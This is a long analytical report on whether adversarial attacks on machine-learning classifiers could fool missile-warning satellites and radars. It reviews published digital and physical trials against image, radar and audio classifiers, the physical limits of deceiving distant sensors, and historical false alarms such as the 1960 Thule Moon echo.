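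Zhang and colleagues also argue that, digital attacks aside, AI adds no vulnerability to SAR that anyone would exploit in practice. They see no reason for an attacker to use a method that fools only software, because transmitters that send false radar signals can fool people as well. This is persuasive for an attacker who has such a transmitter and can track the radar accurately, but less so for one who has neither and could attach a few objects to a vehicle, as Ye and colleagues propose, though their results come from simulation.

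### Detecting an attack by the classifier's doubt

Ye and colleagues also tested a way to detect tampered images. A *Bayesian neural network* learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, so it can classify the same image many times with slightly different weights. If the answers agree, the training data probably covered images of that kind, but if they differ, the image is unlike anything the network has learned and may have been tampered with.

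The team measured this disagreement as

uncertainty = H(average of the answers) − average of H(each answer),

where each answer is a set of probabilities for the ten vehicles and H is its entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose that one set of weights is certain the image shows a tank and another is certain it shows a truck. Each answer has an entropy of zero, but their average is an even split, with an entropy of one bit, so the uncertainty is one bit. If both sets of weights instead give an even split, the two terms cancel and the uncertainty is zero. The image is then ambiguous, but the network has no sign of being outside its experience.

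The system flags an image as attacked if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Ye and colleagues ran tests that each used 500 attacked images and 500 untouched ones. When they allowed the system to wrongly flag 20% of the untouched images, it caught 81% to 92% of the attacked ones. With a limit of 10%, it caught 66% to 86%. The system also marked the parts of the image that had most influenced the classification, which would show an analyst where to look. With 50 pixels marked, it pointed to 55% to 91% of the scatterers.

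A "false alarm" in this experiment is an untouched image that the system mistakes for an attacked one, not a false report of a launch. The rate would still be unusable in missile warning. At the Space Force's figure of about 6,500 potential events a month, a detector that wrongly flagged 20% would produce about 1,300 false warnings of tampering a month, or 43 a day. If one event that month did involve tampering and the detector caught it, the crew would have to find that warning among the 1,300 false ones.

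About one in five real launches would also be flagged as suspicious. A crew that ignored flagged events would miss those launches. Investigating every flagged event would take much of the labour that a classifier is supposed to save, and the crew might learn to dismiss the flags. Halving the false-alarm rate to 10% would still leave about 650 needless warnings a month and would let more attacks through.

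With one attack a month, the detector could wrongly flag only about one event in 6,500, or 0.015%, for half its warnings to be correct. A test with 500 untouched images is far too small to establish such a low rate. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or 39 false warnings a month. Using equal numbers of attacked and untouched images is suitable for a first comparison of methods, but the results don't show this problem.

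The scatterers in the experiment were meant only to change the classifier's answer, but an attacker could also try to keep the uncertainty low to avoid detection. Miller and colleagues argue that an attacker may know less about a separate detector. That offers little protection here, because the same network supplies both the label and the uncertainty, and anyone who obtained a copy could study both. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, note that researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, but others had found them ineffective.

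### Radar recordings of movement

A missile-warning radar classifies moving objects, so recordings of movement are more relevant to it than pictures of parked vehicles. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked classifiers that recognise hand gestures from a small indoor radar. Each input was a sequence of 50 frames showing the distance and speed of whatever reflected the signal. The dataset had 2,347 recordings of nine people making six gestures, such as swiping left or giving a thumbs up. The attacker wanted the classifier to report a particular wrong gesture, so the attack again had to hide one event and fake another.

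White-box attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. When the attacker knew the classifier's design but had trained a copy on different people, the rate fell to between 31% and 79%. An attacker with neither the right design nor the original training data succeeded 18% to 30% of the time. The attacker's knowledge mattered much more here than in RAND's test on small photographs, where an attacker without such knowledge did nearly as well as one who knew everything. Part of the difference may be that these attacks had a harder goal, which was to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. Ozbulak and colleagues also limited the computing time for each attack, and they attribute much of the low success rate to that limit.

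A classifier with a memory, which processes the frames in order and carries information from one to the next, was no harder to fool than the other classifiers tested, although its memory might have been expected to help it detect inconsistencies in an altered sequence. A network that receives a whole sequence has more information than one that classifies single images, but it also has more inputs for an attacker to change.

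Gestures vary in length, averaging about two seconds, so the software pads short recordings to 50 frames with copies of a neutral frame. Ozbulak and colleagues altered only this padding and left the gesture itself untouched. They still made the classifier report a chosen wrong gesture 74% to 84% of the time in white-box attacks, and 25% to 68% of the time when the attacker knew less. Some attacks failed because the gesture was long and left little or no padding to alter.

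Missile tracks also vary in length, and sensors sometimes miss an object for a while, so software for classifying tracks may have to fill gaps. There is no public information on whether any warning system does this in a way that an attacker could exploit. A system's developers could check fairly easily by changing the filler in recorded tracks and seeing whether the classification changes. An attacker would need access to the data inside the system, because changing what the radar observes would not alter the filler.

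The gesture recordings still differ from a warning radar's data in important ways. Each one contains a single gesture, and the six gestures are about equally common, with 360 to 436 examples of each. The dataset has no category for "nothing of interest", which would cover most of what a warning radar detects. A hand can also start, stop and turn at any time, while a missile whose engines have cut out follows a path set almost entirely by gravity, so ordinary software can check that path.

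SAR images are even less like the data a missile-warning system uses. Each MSTAR image shows a stationary vehicle in the centre of the frame, with enough detail for a trained analyst to tell a tank from a truck. An early-warning radar may have only the strength of the echo, the object's speed and position, and perhaps a *range profile*, which shows how the echo is spread along the line of sight. With fewer measurements, an attacker has fewer things to change, but the classifier also has less information. The classifiers whose accuracy fell from 97% to 8% had to choose among ten vehicles known in advance, each with plenty of training images, whereas a warning radar's classifier may have to recognise a missile that nobody has tracked before.

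## Outdoor and over-the-air trials

Researchers have also tested attacks that change what a sensor detects. They have filmed printed patterns from the air, put patches on people in front of thermal cameras and sent altered recordings by radio. The successful attacks worked from 60 metres or less, and the attackers mostly had complete knowledge of the classifier. One well-developed radar attack exists only as noise added in software.

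### A jeep filmed from the air

Zhang and colleagues at RAND drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote site with buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a professional photographer filmed it with a drone flying at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In some runs the jeep carried printed patterns, and in others the patterns lay on the ground along its route. The attacker had complete knowledge of the three detection models, which were the same as in the team's digital test. The team used published methods meant to keep the patterns effective after printing and at different apparent sizes.

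The patterns had cut detection to nearly zero in software, but outdoors their effect depended on the drone's height. At 100 feet (30 metres), they made two of the models mark the jeep as two objects. The patterns stopped working above roughly that height because the camera could no longer capture them clearly.

Detecting the jeep as two objects is a serious error by the usual measures, but either detection would still lead an analyst to the jeep. The equivalent in missile warning would be two tracks for one missile, which might cause a miscount but would hardly prevent an alarm.

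Printing and distance probably weakened the attack less than the gap between the digital and outdoor results suggests. For the digital test, the team pasted patterns into the same image collections used to train the models. The outdoor footage showed a jeep, which was not a category in any of the models, in a desert, which two of them were not designed for. One model often labelled the jeep a building even without a pattern. But models that classified the jeep this unreliably should have been easy to fool, which makes the attack's failure above 100 feet more convincing.

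Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding something from a surveillance sensor at a realistic distance might take patterns at least as large as a football field, which would be too large for moving vehicles. They also suggest that defenders run detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, because a pattern that works at one scale is very unlikely to work at all of them.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

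The RAND team's figure of one detection every 3.3 seconds assumes video at 30 frames a second and a pattern that works in 99% of frames. The 99% favours the attacker and did not come from the drone trial. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a note that they treated the frames as independent, but a pattern fixed to a roof would probably fail in clusters. If the failures came in one-second bursts, perhaps when the vehicle turned and the light caught the pattern badly, the same 1% of frames would amount to one burst every 100 seconds. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 1.4 kilometres between bursts, compared with 46 metres between detections if failures were independent.

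Clustering also helps the defender. Thirty detections in a row are good evidence of a real vehicle, while isolated ones could pass for random errors. The defender would find it easier to start a track but harder to keep it. In the extreme case, a pattern works perfectly from some angles and never from others. The result then depends on who controls the angle, and the RAND team points out that the attacker usually doesn't.

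The calculation also depends on the frame rate. As an illustration, a satellite might record an image of a missile every ten seconds during the three minutes that its engines burn. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of success in each of the 18 images would have a 0.99¹⁸, or 83%, chance of escaping detection in all of them. A video camera would record 5,400 frames in the same three minutes, and the attacker's chance would be practically zero. The 3.3-second figure is therefore reassuring about video, but much less so about sensors that record images less often.

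### Cars seen from 40 and 60 metres

Patterns have worked from greater heights than in RAND's trial. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. The attacker again had full knowledge of the detector. The team also designed the patterns using images of the same street and car park taken from the same heights, which few real attackers could do.

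The team measured the detector's score for the presence of an object. With the patterns in place, the cars' average scores fell by 25% to 80%. The paper gives the upper figure as 85%, but the largest average fall in its results is 80%. A car is hidden only if its score falls below the detection threshold. If a car scores 0.9 without a pattern and the threshold is 0.5, a 25% fall leaves it at about 0.68, still detected, while an 80% fall leaves it at 0.18, and the detector misses it.

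Du and colleagues tried placing patterns on the car's roof and on the ground around the car. For the side street, the average falls in score were:

| Pattern | Digital test | Grey car outdoors | White car outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Around the car | 81% | 57% | 25% |
| Random pattern on the roof | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |

The outdoor figures are for parked cars in sunlight. The roof pattern worked at least as well outdoors as it had in digital tests. The pattern around the car was the more effective of the two digitally, but clearly the less effective outdoors. The attack with the higher digital success rate can therefore be the weaker one in practice.

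Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest this is because a pattern around a car works by changing the car's surroundings, so small errors in placement or viewpoint spoil it, while a pattern on the roof moves with the car and stays aligned. The difference would matter for a missile, which within seconds leaves behind anything placed around its launcher.

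The outdoor trial did not test random patterns, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from the adversarial design and how much from covering part of the roof with a large poster. In their own digital test, Woo and Lee found that a random roof pattern reduced the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 20%, and an optimised one reduced it to 6%. Most of the reduction therefore required no knowledge of the detector. In the digital car-park test by Du and colleagues, a random pattern cut scores by 51%, twice the fall that the optimised pattern caused for the white car in the real car park.

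Woo and Lee's paper and Du and colleagues' paper together provide only one set of outdoor evidence. Woo and Lee describe printing patterns and filming cars, but they credit their table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and the scores and total numbers of frames are identical in both papers.

In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that patterns placed around objects work in real scenes and transfer well between aerial detectors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage that fooled three groups of detectors 66% to 73% of the time, but the vehicle was a 1:18 scale model. A model two metres from the camera looks as large as a real car 36 metres away, but the images lack the haze and vibration of a real flight. Even without these, the success rate was lower than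 in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

### People in front of thermal cameras

Trials with thermal cameras resemble infrared missile warning more closely, because the attacker has to alter a pattern of heat. But the targets have mostly been people standing a few metres away. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put cold patches on people's clothing and photographed the wearers from 4.8 to 8.4 metres away. The attacker could not inspect the detector but could query it while designing the pattern. The patches hid the wearer in every test image up to 6 metres. The success rate fell to 87% at 7.8 metres and 85% at 8.4 metres, and was 93% overall. As in the drone trial, the attack weakened as the target filled fewer pixels.

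Against the same detector, the digital version had succeeded only 62% of the time. The people in the trial were probably easier to hide than those in the digital test, which used a public collection of street scenes, because printing, wind and sensor noise are unlikely to have helped the attacker. Comparing digital and physical success rates is of little use unless the scenes are similar.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, found that how well a patch hid people from a detector depended heavily on the background. Most of the team works at China's National University of Defense Technology, and the paper presents the method as battlefield camouflage. The attacker had full access to the detector. In tests mostly at 2 to 8 metres, a fixed patch hid people 94% of the time indoors, 82% in a field and 53% in a city. Patches designed for each outdoor setting succeeded 91% of the time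 in the field and 80% in the city, but the field patch succeeded only 31% of the time in the city.

The team therefore built a device that can switch between patterns. With the right pattern for the setting, it succeeded 82% of the time in the field and 56% in the city, almost the same as the general-purpose fixed patch. In the abstract, the team attributes success rates of up to 91.55% to switching, but the results closest to that figure come from separate fixed patches. The device could display only coarser patterns than those patches, which may explain its lower success rates. The background behind a rising missile changes between ground, cloud and space within minutes, so a fixed disguise would face the same problem, and a switchable one would have to work much better than this device did.

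The two teams also count success differently. Hu and colleagues consider a person hidden if the detector's score is below 0.5, while Chen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3. Someone who scores 0.4 therefore counts as hidden in the first trial but detected in the second. Operators of a warning system who feared missing a launch could set a low threshold, which would make either attack look less effective.

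Both physical trials tested the pattern only on the detector it was designed to fool, so neither showed whether a physical pattern would transfer to other detectors. Digital tests suggest that transfer would have been poor against some designs. In those tests, Hu and colleagues' pattern fooled several older types of detector about 60% of the time, but a transformer-based detector only 14% of the time. Chen and colleagues' pattern fooled its original target 81% of the time, but a newer detector from the same family only 24% of the time.

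*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that can do more than hide objects. It reports high success in digital and physical tests, both at causing any error and at making the classifier choose a particular wrong category. Faking a launch would require something closer to the second, though turning one object into another is still easier than creating an object where there is none. The paper also describes a defence that detects the attack with an F1 score of up to 99%. This score falls when the defence misses attacks or flags unaltered images.

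Zhang and colleagues wrote in their RAND report that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor, so combining several types would probably defeat them. Attacks on cameras no longer have this limit. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists earlier attacks in which a single physical object fooled both visible-light and thermal detectors. This weakens the case for relying on a visible-light camera paired with a thermal one, but has less bearing on combining infrared with radar, which measures something quite different.

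### Crude changes and radio static

An attacker may not need an adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues considered a hypothetical system that identifies the speaker in intercepted speech and transcribes the words. They used Mandarin recordings from 100 speakers to compare a well-known crafted attack, which adds static too faint for people to notice, with three crude changes to the sound.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
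|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Crafted attack | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the crude changes did far more damage than the crafted attack, but the comparison favours them because the crafted attack was designed to fool a transcription model and was tested on a speaker-identification model. The 70% figure mainly reflects how poorly the attack transferred between the two tasks. In software, the attack succeeded every time against the transcription model it was designed for. In one example, the model transcribed a recording about retreating as an order to continue forward.

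The sampling-rate result is still important. Reducing the rate by only 10% greatly lowered the classifier's accuracy, although listeners could not hear the difference. An attacker could do this with no copy of the classifier and almost no expertise. The defender could respond by training the classifier on recordings with many sampling rates. The crude changes were also easier to detect, since a simple statistical analysis separated them from untouched recordings much more clearly than it did the crafted ones.

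Zhang and colleagues then sent original and crafted recordings through a small radio transmitter. The received sound contained so much static that the transcription software failed on both. They take this as evidence that crafted audio attacks are too fragile for real use, but the test can't establish that because the software failed even without an attack. They also cite a newer method, FAKEBOB, which only requires querying the model and succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air. Such tests typically take place in a quiet room, with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

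### Radar noise that stayed in software

*Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (Guesmi and Alouani, 2022) is the radar study closest to an over-the-air attack. It considers an attacker who transmits noise to make a short-range radar misidentify obstacles. Over three months, a real radar with an effective range of 6 to 10 metres recorded echoes from cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus. The reported success rates, however, come from adding noise to those recordings in software. The paper describes equipment an attacker might use and mentions tests at different distances, but it does not document any transmission.

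Other radar work has the same limitation. RAND only simulated its corner reflectors. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) treats a second radar as the attacker's transmitter, but it simulates its object-concealment attacks on measured data.

Guesmi and Alouani simulated a timing problem that a real transmitter would face. An attacker can rarely know exactly when a radar starts to receive an echo. A standard white-box attack fooled the classifier 87% of the time when the noise lined up perfectly with the echo, but only 1% of the time when the software shifted the noise by a random delay.

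They then designed noise to work at any delay and to stay within the radar's own frequency range, so that a filter could not remove it. This version succeeded 84% of the time with a filter in place. However, it was also allowed to be 25 times as strong as the noise in the test where success had dropped to 1%, so the better design doesn't account for all of the improvement. At a lower strength, the crafted noise succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 17% for random noise, so careful design did make a difference here, unlike in RAND's audio comparison. The attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier throughout, and the attack failed without a direct line of sight to the radar.

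### From metres to thousands of kilometres

A warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit is about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. The table compares that distance with the distances in trials where a camera photographed a physical adversarial attack.

| Trial | Range | Attacker's knowledge | Result | Satellite's distance as a multiple of the longest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, jeep | Up to about 30 m | Complete | Jeep marked as two objects | 1.2 million |
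| Du and colleagues, cars | 40 and 60 m | Complete | Scores fell 25–80% | 600,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, people (fixed patch) | Mostly 2–8 m | Complete | 53–94% hidden | 4.5 million |
| Hu and colleagues, people | 4.8–8.4 m | Queries only | 85–100% hidden | 4.3 million |

These multiples exaggerate the difference, because a satellite's telescope resolves far more detail at a given distance than a drone's camera does. The number of pixels the target fills would be a better basis for comparison. That measure still doesn't favor the attacker, since a distant exhaust plume may fill only a few pixels, and the attacks in both the drone trial and the thermal trial with cold patches weakened as the target shrank in the image.

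The radar evidence comes from conditions just as unlike those of missile warning. Early-warning radars track objects thousands of kilometres away, whereas the campus radar worked at 10 metres or less. Guesmi and Alouani themselves consider adversarial noise impractical against a type of radar that operates over hundreds of kilometres, because the path between the transmitter and receiver is too complex.

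## Physical obstacles to deceiving warning satellites and radars

An attacker can try to deceive a warning sensor by changing the scene it observes, sending energy into it, or altering its data afterwards. An outsider could in principle do the first two, but altering the data requires access to the defender's network.

### What a distant satellite can resolve

The smallest detail that a telescope can separate is roughly

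detail = λR / D,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, R is the distance and D is the telescope's diameter. As an illustration, take infrared light with a wavelength of three thousandths of a millimetre and a telescope one metre across. From geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, the smallest detail is about 110 metres wide.

Real pixels are probably more than 100 metres wide. According to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from the American think tank CSIS, the SBIRS satellites image the whole surface of the Earth every ten seconds. Covering the visible face of the Earth with 100-metre pixels would take about 13 billion of them for each image. Wide coverage and frequent images require coarser pixels, although SBIRS also has sensors that can stare at a smaller area.

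A pixel 100 metres wide covers 10,000 square metres and records a single brightness. The printed patterns in the outdoor trials depended on contrasts between small patches, which a pixel that large would average together. Zhang and colleagues at RAND suggested a pattern the size of a football field for a surveillance sensor about 250 kilometres away. From geosynchronous orbit, a football field would fill about half of one pixel. Even a crude pattern of ten pixels by ten would require the attacker to control the heat coming from a square kilometre.

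A distant satellite can still measure how a rocket's brightness changes over time and how it moves. SBIRS observes in two infrared bands, so a three-minute burn imaged every ten seconds would give 18 positions and 36 brightness values. That is much closer to a list of 40 track features than to a photograph with a million pixels. If the linear explanation of adversarial examples is right, tiny changes to so few values would have little effect on a classifier's output, but distance does not give this protection against large changes.

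### Imitating or concealing a rocket burn

To pass for a launch, a fake must be very hot and also move like a rocket. According to CSIS, the Air Force used SBIRS to track 8,000 infrared events in 2014 and more than 7,000 in the first eight months of 2015. The sensors pick up explosions, fires and plane crashes, but these mostly stay in one place or fade quickly, while a rocket accelerates upwards for minutes.

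A decoy must also resemble a missile plume in both infrared bands. Water vapour in the lower atmosphere absorbs some infrared wavelengths so strongly that a satellite observing in them can barely detect the ground, but a plume stands out once the rocket has climbed above most of the vapour. A large fire might therefore match a plume in one band and be nearly invisible in another. American intelligence also keeps a catalogue of the infrared signatures of missiles and aircraft, which analysts can compare with a suspicious event.

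The most obvious way to meet all these conditions is to launch a rocket. A harmless rocket that resembled a missile would mislead operators as well as a classifier, so it would be ordinary deception.

An attacker trying to hide a launch can't remove much of the missile's heat without giving up range or payload, because the heat comes from burning the propellant that carries the missile to its target. Clouds may hide the start of the burn, but the missile soon rises above them.

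A second satellite adds a check on height. One satellite measures only the direction of a heat source, so a plume high in the atmosphere can appear in the same pixel as a fire on the ground far behind it. Suppose two satellites view the same area from opposite sides, each at 30 degrees from the vertical. A plume 30 kilometres up would line up with two points on the ground about 35 kilometres apart, while a ground fire would appear at the same point in both views. The calculation is simple geometry and needs no machine learning, but it requires software that combines the two views quickly. SmallSat News (2026) reports that the Space Development Agency, the Pentagon body building a new low-orbit network, had not yet fully demonstrated timely three-dimensional tracks.

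### Radar tracks and the law of gravity

A radar measures an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar, and the way the antenna is pointing gives its direction. Once a missile's engines stop, it coasts under gravity, so its position and velocity at one moment (three numbers each) are enough to calculate the rest of its path.

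Suppose a radar measures distance, speed and two angles each time it looks at an object. Ten looks produce 40 numbers. Six numbers define the trajectory of a coasting object, so the 40 measurements must satisfy 34 constraints. A gradient-based attack that changed all 40 numbers independently would almost certainly produce a path that no coasting object could follow.

A valid false trajectory is easy to calculate but much harder to deliver to the radar, because the echoes must arrive from the right part of the sky as the imaginary missile moves. A transmitter on the ground or on a ship is in the wrong place to do this, and a second radar elsewhere would receive no echo to confirm the first radar's detection.

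Most American warning radars also track satellites, so they can compare a new track with known orbits. To pass for a particular satellite, a missile would have to match the satellite's expected position and velocity, but it would then be in orbit and would not come down on its target. If an unknown object's calculated path meets the ground, that also shows it is not a satellite in a stable orbit. A weapon that entered orbit would pass this test until it braked to descend.

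An adversarial example aimed at a neural network does not change this arithmetic. However, the checks protect the system only if it applies them to every track, including those the classifier has rejected. Whether American software runs the checks before or after the classifier is not public.

In space, gravity carries a light balloon and a heavy warhead released together along nearly the same path, so radar has to tell them apart by subtler differences in their echoes. Machine-learning software that picks out warheads from decoys is therefore more vulnerable to deception than software that only has to recognise an incoming object.

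### Sending energy into the sensor

A laser can dazzle a satellite's optical sensor temporarily or blind it permanently. The United States tested a laser against a satellite in 1997, and in 2006 it said that a ground-based laser in China had illuminated one of its satellites. In a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Raju and Erästö (2023) concluded from the limited public evidence that none of the United States, China and Russia appeared to have a laser weapon in operational use against satellites.

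Dazzling a sensor is much simpler than making a false missile appear in its images, but crude dazzling alerts the crew that something is wrong. A false plume made of light would have to move correctly through many images and look right in each spectral band. The attacker would also have to make the same event appear from another angle in a second satellite's images.

Interfering with early-warning satellites could be enough for someone who wants to cause a crisis, even without a false launch report. Raju and Erästö call any attack on these satellites extremely escalatory, because the targeted state might take it as preparation for a nuclear first strike.

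Radars are easier to reach with false signals than infrared satellites. An infrared sensor only collects light, whereas a radar transmits radio waves and listens for their return, so an adversary can record the waves and send back false echoes. Transmitters that do this are an established part of electronic warfare, and RAND bases its main argument against adversarial examples in radar on them.

### RAND's case against fooling only the software

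Zhang and colleagues see "no operational sense" in using noise that deceives only the software when a transmitter could also deceive analysts. They do not determine whether such transmitters would work and recommend a separate study.

The argument concerns radars that make images of the ground, whereas early-warning radars track objects in flight, but the reasoning carries over well to faking a launch. A false missile has to convince the crew and match the data from other sensors, so the attacker needs a realistic signal anyway. At most, the attacker might add a minor adjustment to this ordinary deception to get the signal past a filter trained to remove false tracks.

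The reasoning is weaker for someone hiding a launch. Strong radio noise might hide a missile from everyone, but the crew would notice and report the noise, and in a crisis their commanders might treat it as a sign of attack. A slight change that led the software to dismiss the missile's track could leave the rest of the display looking normal.

RAND's own speech experiment supports this objection, because the crafted attack was harder to detect than the crude changes. Zhang and colleagues say such an attack could be extremely effective for concealment if anyone could carry it out. They also argue that an adversarial attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model on specific examples is easy. A government hiding a series of missile tests would therefore have good reason to prefer a method that nobody noticed.

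A subtle attack takes more skill than drowning out the missile's echo with strong noise, which doesn't have to line up with the echo. The subtle attacker must predict how the echo will look when it reaches the receiver and combine the false signal with it precisely. In Guesmi and Alouani's simulation, crafted noise became almost useless once it no longer lined up with the echo.

Whether people could see a change in the raw signal doesn't matter if they never look at it, and warning crews work mainly with processed reports and tracks. If the software deletes a rejected track without telling the crew, a subtle attack and a crude imitation of clutter leave the same gap on the screen. The subtle attack's only advantage is that it is harder to detect for programs that monitor the signal and investigators who later study the recordings. RAND's argument therefore seems right about false alarms and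 about attackers who don't mind being discovered. It does not rule out the narrow case of a technically advanced government that wants to hide a launch and keep the method secret.

### Altering the data afterwards

An intruder in the defender's network avoids the physical obstacles but has the least need for an adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder who can subtly alter the data could also launch "more-destructive attacks". With enough access, the intruder could delete a track or stop the warning messages.

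Raju and Erästö found few detailed reports of cyberattacks on space systems. As of 2023, the most recent concerned the attack on customers' equipment in Viasat's satellite communications network, which coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The attackers disrupted service for the Ukrainian military and knocked more than 5,000 German wind turbines offline without having to mislead a classifier.

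An adversarial example might be worthwhile for an intruder with only partial access, such as one who can alter the images passing through one relay station but cannot reach the software that forms tracks or sends reports. Removing the images would leave an obvious gap, but small changes might go unnoticed. A missed launch could then look like a classifier error, and engineers might retrain it instead of searching for an intruder.

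Ordinary computer security can block much of this tampering. If the satellite digitally signs its data, even the smallest change makes the signature invalid, so checking it exposes a perturbation too small for a person to see as easily as a large one. The signature protects the data only between signing and checking, so an intruder who controls a computer at either end can still alter the data undetected.

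### Closer satellites

The Space Development Agency plans at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, some to track missiles and others to relay data. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to make another attempt to launch 21 data satellites* (2026) counted 63 satellites of the first operational generation in orbit on 9 October 2026, all of them relays. That generation will also include 28 tracking satellites, and the agency expects to start using it in 2027. The Government Accountability Office's *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026) reports that the programme is behind schedule and over its initial cost estimates.

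A satellite 1,000 kilometres up is 36 times closer to the ground than one in geosynchronous orbit. With the same telescope, it could distinguish details about 3 metres wide and would collect about 1,300 times (36²) as much light from a small heat source, while the background light in each pixel would stay roughly the same. Derek Tournear, then director of the Space Development Agency, said in 2022 that low satellites detect dim heat better than high ones, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported.

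These gains mostly hurt an attacker who wants to hide. They also restore some of the fine detail that distance removes, so a large pattern on the ground could matter again. Cheap satellites carry smaller telescopes, though, which limits how much detail they recover. From 1,000 kilometres away, a telescope 10 centimetres across could resolve details about 30 metres wide, which is too coarse to show markings on a missile.

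Any disguise is harder to maintain against a moving satellite. A geosynchronous satellite stays above the same place, so an attacker knows the viewing angle in advance. But a satellite 1,000 kilometres up travels about 1,300 kilometres during a missile's three-minute burn. If it starts directly above the launch site, its line of sight tilts by more than 50 degrees, and other satellites watch from other angles. AFCEA's *Resilient MWT MEO Program Overview* shows that the Pentagon plans further layers in medium, geosynchronous and polar orbits, so an attacker would need a deception that worked from every layer.

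Satellites in low orbit are easier to attack directly, though. Raju and Erästö write that existing ground-launched anti-satellite missiles can reach low orbits but not geosynchronous orbit, and that states might be more willing to attack tracking satellites in low orbit than the traditional warning satellites. Losing one satellite among hundreds would do less damage, which is much of the reason for building so many.

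### Processing in orbit

A satellite that analyses its own images can send warnings faster and transmit less data, but if it sends down only what its classifier accepts, nobody on the ground can examine an image that the classifier wrongly rejected. Identical software on every satellite would also make them prone to the same mistakes, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it appeared. Using several manufacturers may reduce this risk if each writes its own software.

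According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the agency's officials have said that for now they may need to process the tracking satellites' data on the ground and send the results back up to the relays, because equipment from different manufacturers might not communicate properly. This could delay warnings, but it would give the defender a chance to keep the original images and check them with different software.

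GAO says each satellite needs replacing about every five years. An attacker's knowledge of a particular sensor would therefore go out of date quickly. The defender's training data would also become outdated, since a classifier trained on one generation of sensors may make new errors on the next.

### Dimmer targets

Hypersonic glide weapons weaken several of these protections. A rocket with a bright plume still launches them, so the launch is no easier to hide. The glider then separates and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, where a satellite has to detect its much fainter heat against the warm Earth. A 2023 CSIS report, quoted by SpaceNews, compares the glider to "a slightly brighter candle in a sea of candles". The report also warns that one fast missile can look like several objects.

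Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plume is 50 times as bright as a detector's reporting threshold and a glider is only 1.2 times as bright. Hiding the plume would require cutting its brightness by 98%, compared with 17% for the glider. A disguise that is useless during launch might therefore work later in the flight. More sensitive sensors would make the glider harder to hide, but they would also detect more faint clutter that could be mistaken for one.

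Radar helps less against hypersonic gliders than against ballistic missiles. Scientific American's *Hypersonic Weapons Can’t Hide from New Eyes in Space* explains that a ground radar usually has the advantage of a cold, featureless sky behind its target. But it cannot see below the horizon. An object at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres comes into view about 3,700 kilometres away, and a glider at 50 kilometres comes into view about 800 kilometres away. The glider can also turn, so its position and velocity at one moment do not determine the rest of its path. For much of the flight, there may be no radar data to check the satellite detections against.

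In the CSIS report *Getting on Track*, Dahlgren recommends placing sensors in a variety of orbits and designing the network to track missiles early and continuously. Companies that build such sensors helped fund the report, which is a reason for some caution about its advice to buy more of them. Still, if a track begins with the bright launch and continues unbroken, software has good grounds to keep following a faint object that a classifier would reject without that history. Observing other wavelengths may also help. Dahlgren told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable*, that chemical reactions around a glider may release light that current sensors do not look for, which would give an attacker another signal to suppress.

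## What real false alarms and sensor deception show

Warning sensors have mistaken harmless things for missiles without anyone trying to deceive them. Radar echoes from the Moon in 1960, sunlight on cloud in 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 caused the three best-known false alarms. Each time, the misleading signal came through the sensor, as it would in a physical attack. The American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 are less useful here because they arose inside computers. Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* that simulated data caused the first and a faulty chip caused the second.

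### Radar echoes from the Moon, 1960

In the late 1950s the US Air Force began building three large radar sites to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first, at Thule in Greenland, began operating around 1 October 1960. Its search radars sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and computers estimated an object's path from its echoes. On 5 October the rising Moon set off a level five alarm at NORAD, the highest level at the time.

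The radar had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, so echoes from targets within range returned within about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.5 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, and the software presumably matched the echo to a later one, which would have made the Moon look like something much closer.

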